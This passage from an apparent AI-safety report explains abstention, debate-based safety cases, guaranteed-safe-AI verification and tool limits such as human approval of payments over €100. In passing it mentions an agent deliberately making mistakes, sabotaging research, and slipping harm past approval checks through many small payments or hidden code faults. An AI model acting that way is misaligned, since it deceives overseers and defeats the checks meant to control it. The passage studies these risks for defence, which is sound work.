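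An agent could also use selective prediction, passing uncertain decisions to a person. AISI points out that this removes difficult cases from training, and a model may have the most to learn from those. Abstention does not help with confident mistakes, and a model that made mistakes deliberately would have no reason to abstain. Stopping mid-task can also cause harm, for example when an agent has moved only half of a company's files.

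### Safety cases and world models

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Buhl and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. They combine theory and tests in four claims:

- Training has made the agent good at debate.
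- An agent that is good at debate is mostly honest.
- Online training keeps it from becoming much less honest in use.
- The setting can tolerate some errors.

The last claim reflects the problem with ε and rules out uses in which one chosen error would be disastrous. The second claim depends on theorems about debates in which neither side can improve its strategy. AISI notes that these guarantees hold only if training gets close enough to that point. If each claim has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that all four are true is between 80% and 95%, depending on how much the possible failures overlap. Buhl and colleagues present the argument as a sketch and list the research still needed to make it convincing.

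After a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire in 2006 and 14 people died, Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that its safety case had become a paperwork exercise, weakened by a general assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway. A safety case written by a system's developer needs reviewers who actively look for false claims in it.

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple and colleagues (2024) propose a more ambitious approach with three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world; a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which proves that, according to the world model, the system meets the specification. The world model can allow for a range of possibilities instead of predicting exactly what will happen, as long as reality stays within that range.

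Dickson (2024) objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that a proof applies to the model and not to the physical world, and that nobody has the data to model systems like the human body accurately enough. This objection is strong for a general-purpose agent, because a specification that forbids harmful advice would need a model of how millions of people react to what they read. The objection is much weaker for collision avoidance, where the equations of motion are well known and engineers can add a margin for wind and sensor errors. The altitude check described above is a small system of this type, with a terrain map as its world model.

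Developers can apply the same idea to agents by limiting their tools. If a payment system requires a person's approval for any payment over €100, engineers can prove that it does so by analysing the payment software alone. The proof holds for every prompt, whether or not the model recognises that it is being tested. It does not cover harm done through permitted actions, such as giving false advice, making many small payments, or writing code with a hidden fault that a person then approves.
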